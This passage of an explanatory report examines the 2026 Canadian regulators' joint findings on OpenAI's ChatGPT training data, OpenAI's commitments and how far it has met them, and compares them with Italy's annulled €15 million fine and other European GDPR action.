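The CAI did not accept the archive. Quebec's law requires a company to destroy or anonymize personal information once it has served its purpose, and OpenAI had not specifically told users that it might keep their information as a historical record. The CAI recommended that OpenAI either tell users this or else destroy or anonymize the information.

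### Releasing ChatGPT despite known problems

The accountability finding draws on the other failures. OpenAI had an external privacy officer, security procedures and, from 2023, a network of outside experts to look for risks. But it released ChatGPT without measuring how accurate it was about people or adopting a retention policy. The regulators quoted an OpenAI co-founder who told the press that accuracy was the company's biggest concern before launch because "the model likes to fabricate things". He said OpenAI went ahead after limited tests suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than other models.

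OpenAI did not deny the quotation but argued that the regulators should not rely on it. The objection was fair, because the regulators had said they would use press reports only for context, yet treated this one as evidence that OpenAI knew the risks. The finding holds without the quotation, because OpenAI confirmed that the accuracy assessment was missing and the retention policy unfinished. In *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), commissioner Diane McLeod called OpenAI's lack of attention to privacy "very troubling" and noted that ChatGPT appeared nearly two decades after privacy law began to cover Canadian businesses.

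### What the regulators asked for and what they got

The regulators made their recommendations in the Preliminary Report. OpenAI answered with measures it had already taken and commitments that it negotiated with them.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including social media and forums | Masks identifying details after collection; made no listed commitment to stop |
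| Untrain the models or show why this is impossible | Said that untraining is not currently feasible; retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Train future models only on personal information with valid consent | Trains on masked data; made no listed commitment to limit training in this way |
| Show a permanent, prominent warning about sharing sensitive information | Promised a notice before a signed-out user's first prompt, and advice in a blog post |
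| Tell users how accurate ChatGPT is about people, and link to sources or flag facts without one | Publishes test results; links to sources when ChatGPT searches the web |
| Set retention periods for training datasets and raw web data | Adopted criteria for when to archive data |

The OPC judged these responses by whether they served the intent of each recommendation. Retiring the two models stops ChatGPT from using weights that OpenAI trained unlawfully. Masking is a weaker substitute for excluding social media and forums, because OpenAI still collects the original posts.

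The regulators also differ in how they present measures that none of them could fully verify. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada states as fact that OpenAI developed its current models with the new safeguards, while the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta writes in its version of the same summary that OpenAI "has indicated" this.

### Four regulators, three outcomes

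The OPC found the case as a whole well-founded and conditionally resolved, meaning OpenAI broke the law but will have fixed the breach if it keeps its promises. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators found it well-founded and unresolved because OpenAI still lacked valid consent for scraped data. They still joined in the recommendations and in monitoring OpenAI's progress.

The CAI considered the problems with purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, and those with consent and retention unresolved. The summary table from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but the full report shows that retention is too. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI violated Canada privacy laws in ChatGPT initial training, regulators say*, correctly reported that OpenAI had avoided fines, but wrote that all four regulators had conditionally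 accepted its improvements, when the CAI had done so only in part.

The Commission d'accès à l'information's (CAI) *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026) lists four Quebec-specific recommendations. OpenAI's listed commitments fully match only one, which is to give earlier notice to people who use ChatGPT without an account. The commitments do not include checking what people knew when websites first collected their information, turning off training on chats by default, or meeting the CAI's conditions for archived data. Scassa sees the divided result as a setback for joint investigations, which had been helping to harmonize privacy rules across Canada.

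### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

By early December 2026, all the deadlines had passed. The blog post is the only commitment that public evidence shows OpenAI carried out. paNOW reported that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published it.

| Deadline | Commitment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At publication, May 6, 2026 | Publish a blog post for Canadians about privacy and promote it in the media | Post published, according to OpenAI |
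| August 6, 2026 | Explain the sources of training data more fully | Unconfirmed |
| August 6, 2026 | Warn signed-out web users about training and sensitive information before their first prompt | Unconfirmed |
| November 6, 2026 | Make data exports easier to use and explain how to challenge them | Unconfirmed |
| November 6, 2026 | Report to the regulators on safeguards for archived datasets | Unconfirmed |
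| November 6, 2026 | Test whether models can refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives | Unconfirmed |
| Quarterly until all commitments are met | Send the regulators evidence of compliance | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI may have met the deadlines for commitments marked "unconfirmed", since it sends its quarterly reports to the regulators and did not promise to publish them. Those reports cover only the commitments in the table, which do not include the masking tool's performance, so the OPC would need to ask for further evidence to know whether the tool keeps working. Federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne has said that his office, the OPC, will keep monitoring OpenAI.

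No follow-up report, order, fine or court challenge over the May findings appears to have become public. The *Newsroom* of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC lists none up to November 25, 2026. OpenAI had little reason to go to court over recommendations alone. The CAI will consider how OpenAI carries out the recommendations when deciding whether to issue orders.

OpenAI is, however, contesting an order from the OIPC-BC in a separate case. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over worrying behaviour but had not told the police. According to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the OIPC-BC asked OpenAI for information about its policies and her use of ChatGPT, and opened an investigation in June 2026 after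 the company did not comply. The OIPC-BC ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September, and OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behaviour.

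## How does the Canadian case compare with European action against ChatGPT?

Italy acted against ChatGPT sooner than Canada did and, unlike the Canadian regulators, fined OpenAI. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, holding that Ireland's regulator had jurisdiction over the case. No other European regulator had issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch by then, so the annulment left Europe with no ruling in force to compare with the Canadian one.

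### Italy's block and its nine conditions

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

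The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the concerns behind that order. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, and it appeared to have no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also got facts about people wrong, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all of these concerns.

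On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and give everyone a way to object to it. It had to correct false statements about people on request, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. Finally, it had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on either consent or legitimate interests instead.

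OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis. On April 28 it told the Garante that it had met the conditions due by then, and the regulator let ChatGPT return. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the changes included a form that lets people in the EU refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct inaccurate data and offered an email address and a form in the meantime.

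The block therefore led to changes in the product within a month, although some were modest. For example, the first age check relied on whatever date of birth a new user typed in.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante adopted its final decision on November 2, 2024 and published it on December 20. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the grounds. According to the Garante, OpenAI had:

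- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach;
- failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy;
- released ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages;
- failed to carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The last ground concerned how OpenAI had run that campaign. In May 2023 OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The regulator objected three days later, and found OpenAI's later plans for television and newspapers unlikely to reach enough people.

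The ground on legal basis concerns only whether OpenAI had chosen a basis in time, and leaves open whether legitimate interests can justify scraping the web. OpenAI gave the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali a data protection impact assessment, a document in which a company weighs the risks of using personal data. Its first draft dated from February 24, 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. The Canadian regulators also criticized OpenAI for launching ChatGPT before checking for such risks.

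### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

That ground concerned the "one-stop shop". When a company has its main or only EU office in a member state, that country's regulator leads on processing that affects people in several countries. Until a company has such an office, each national regulator can act in its own territory. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had already started formal proceedings by then, and it reached a decision nine months later.

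The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before Ireland took over. It had sent Ireland its file on conduct it considered ongoing. That conduct probably included ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people, which were among the original concerns but not among the grounds for the fine.

The Tribunale di Roma rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which the national regulators coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the old one has made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that, by its own wording, the opinion "mainly" concerns continuing infringements. The court took "mainly" to mean that the opinion also covers finished ones. It added that a regulator's authority can't depend on how long an infringement lasted, because a judge would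 then have to examine the merits before knowing whether the regulator could hear the case.

This is a sensible argument for a clear rule, but it leaves a gap. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment on the European Law Blog, argues that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and if Ireland can't, no other regulator can. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European regulators are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat a fine by having an EU office recognized a month before a regulator imposed it.

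The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) is more optimistic and presumes that the DPC will take up the allegations. The 2019 opinion partly supports that view, since transferring a case makes little sense if the new regulator can do nothing with it. But the new regulator may have nothing to act on if the infringement has ended, whereas if it is continuing, the regulator can at least act on what happens after the transfer. The critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

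The judgment is probably final. A decision of the Corte di cassazione (2026), Italy's highest court, in another case shows that a tribunal hears challenges to the Garante's penalties only once, and that any further appeal goes to the Corte. The usual deadline for that appeal is six months from the judgment's publication, extended by the August court recess, so it would have passed in late October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal in its timeline of the case.

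OpenAI also objected to the regulators' jurisdiction in Canada, but no court has ruled on those objections. Canada has no lead regulator that can take over from the others, so all four offices kept their authority throughout.

### The European taskforce and Ireland's role

After Italy blocked ChatGPT, regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations. In April 2023 the EDPB created a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate this work. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave only preliminary views, but two of them are directly relevant to the Canadian findings.

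The taskforce said that OpenAI cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by arguing that compliance is technically impossible. It also said that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as fact, whatever OpenAI's purpose in training the model. Warnings about possible errors help, but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The OPC and OIPC-AB took much the same approach to accuracy.

The taskforce did not lead to a series of decisions. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) suggests that several national investigations may have been taken over or paused because Ireland became lead regulator. The Rome judgment supports this, as it records that other regulators sent their files to Ireland. As of March 2026, Ireland's DPC had not published a decision on ChatGPT's launch.

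The DPC has been more active against other AI developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on its models' output. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum sees these cases as proof that regulators can change companies' behaviour without a fine. The OPC took a similar approach with OpenAI. A negotiated change takes effect sooner than a contested fine, but it sets no binding precedent for other companies.

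### Two complaints about false statements

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has brought two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's DPC, which was still handling it in March 2025.

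noyb filed the second that month in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. A man had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and mixed this invention with true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to impose a fine. Neither complaint appears to have produced a published decision.

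The Norwegian case is a hard test of the remedy the OPC accepted in Canada, because web search and blocklists don't change the model weights that produced the story. If the DPC or the Norwegian regulator required OpenAI to correct the model itself, OpenAI would have to do something it told the Canadian regulators it can't currently do.

### How the legitimate-interests test works

The GDPR doesn't put consent first. It lists six legal bases for using personal data, of which consent is one and legitimate interests another. The EDPB explained how the latter applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on December 17, 2024 at the DPC's request. A company has to pass three steps:

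1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The opinion gives the development of a chatbot to assist users as an example.
2. **Necessity.** The company must need the personal data to achieve that purpose, and no less intrusive method may work as well. The amount of data matters here.
3. **Balancing.** The interest must not be outweighed by the rights and interests of the people concerned. This depends on how sensitive the data is, what could happen to them, what they could reasonably expect and what safeguards the company uses.

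For a 2012 public forum post in which someone described a divorce, OpenAI would easily pass the first step. At the second, it would have to show that it needed such posts with the names still in them. At the third, it could not rely only on the post being public, because the opinion also considers where the person posted it and whether they realized it was accessible. Leaving out risky websites, removing identifiers before training and honouring objections would all help OpenAI's case.

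GPT-3.5 would probably fail at the second or third step, since OpenAI had filtered out so little. A later model trained on masked text has a better chance of passing. The GDPR also prohibits using health details, political opinions and other sensitive data unless a separate exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the taskforce warned that data doesn't qualify just because it is accessible online. The exception would not cover a neighbour's post about someone else's illness, because the person who is ill didn't make it public.

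The OPC weighed much the same factors but called the result implied consent, a substitution that Scassa criticized. The European label describes more accurately what the regulator is doing, and it comes with a right to object, but it would not make the factual questions any easier. Europe differs more sharply from British Columbia and Alberta, where good safeguards can't make up for missing consent, so the same masked dataset could be lawful in Europe but unlawful in either province.

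### Where the two cases differ

The Italian and Canadian regulators agreed that privacy law covers personal data scraped from public web pages, and that a company must have a justification for training before it starts. They differed in what they pursued and how.

| | Italy | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Block after 10 days; final decision 19 months later | Report 37 months after the investigation began |
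| Legal ground for training | No legal basis identified in time | No valid consent; too much data collected |
| Accuracy | An early concern, but not a ground for the fine | Breach found by the OPC and OIPC-AB, and in some uses by the OIPC-BC |
| Children | No age checks on users | Children's websites in the training data |
| Remedy | Notices, objection forms, age checks, media campaign | Masking, clearer notices, easier data exports |
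| Penalty | €15 million, annulled | None |

Italy could move quickly because the GDPR allows a regulator to restrict processing before it has finished investigating, a power the OPC lacks. Canada's slower investigation examined the training in more depth, including retention, access and how close to impossible it is to remove one person's data from a model.

Italy's regulator worried about what ChatGPT might tell a 12-year-old, and OpenAI responded in September 2023 with a plan to use Yoti, a company that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie. The Canadian regulators looked mainly at the information OpenAI had collected about children, and did not include age checks among their seven issues.

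### Changing the law

Canada came close to adopting its own version of legitimate interests in Bill C-27, which would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. The bill would have let a company collect or use personal information without consent if the company's interest outweighed any harm to the person and a reasonable person would expect the collection or use. It lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

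Scassa points out that this was an exception to consent, whereas the GDPR treats legitimate interests as an equal alternative to consent. She thinks the exception would still have been awkward to apply to OpenAI. The wording supports her view, because the condition about expectations would have raised the same problem with old forum posts that the OPC faced under PIPEDA. The exception also covered collection and use but not disclosure, so it would not have settled what ChatGPT may tell one user about another person. When the Canadian report appeared in May 2026, the federal government had not introduced a new bill, and British Columbia and Alberta were waiting for one before reforming their own laws.

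The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would make explicit that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, while keeping the balancing test and giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to avoid collecting it and removed what it found.

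According to Orlando and Zampone (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, the EU adopted a companion law on July 8, 2026, that amends the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, but doesn't change the GDPR's rules on training data. The outcome of the wider reform was still uncertain in June, according to ADVANT Nctm. Even if the GDPR proposal passes unchanged, OpenAI would still have to show that it needs the personal data it scrapes. The Canadian regulators found its early training excessive on this point.
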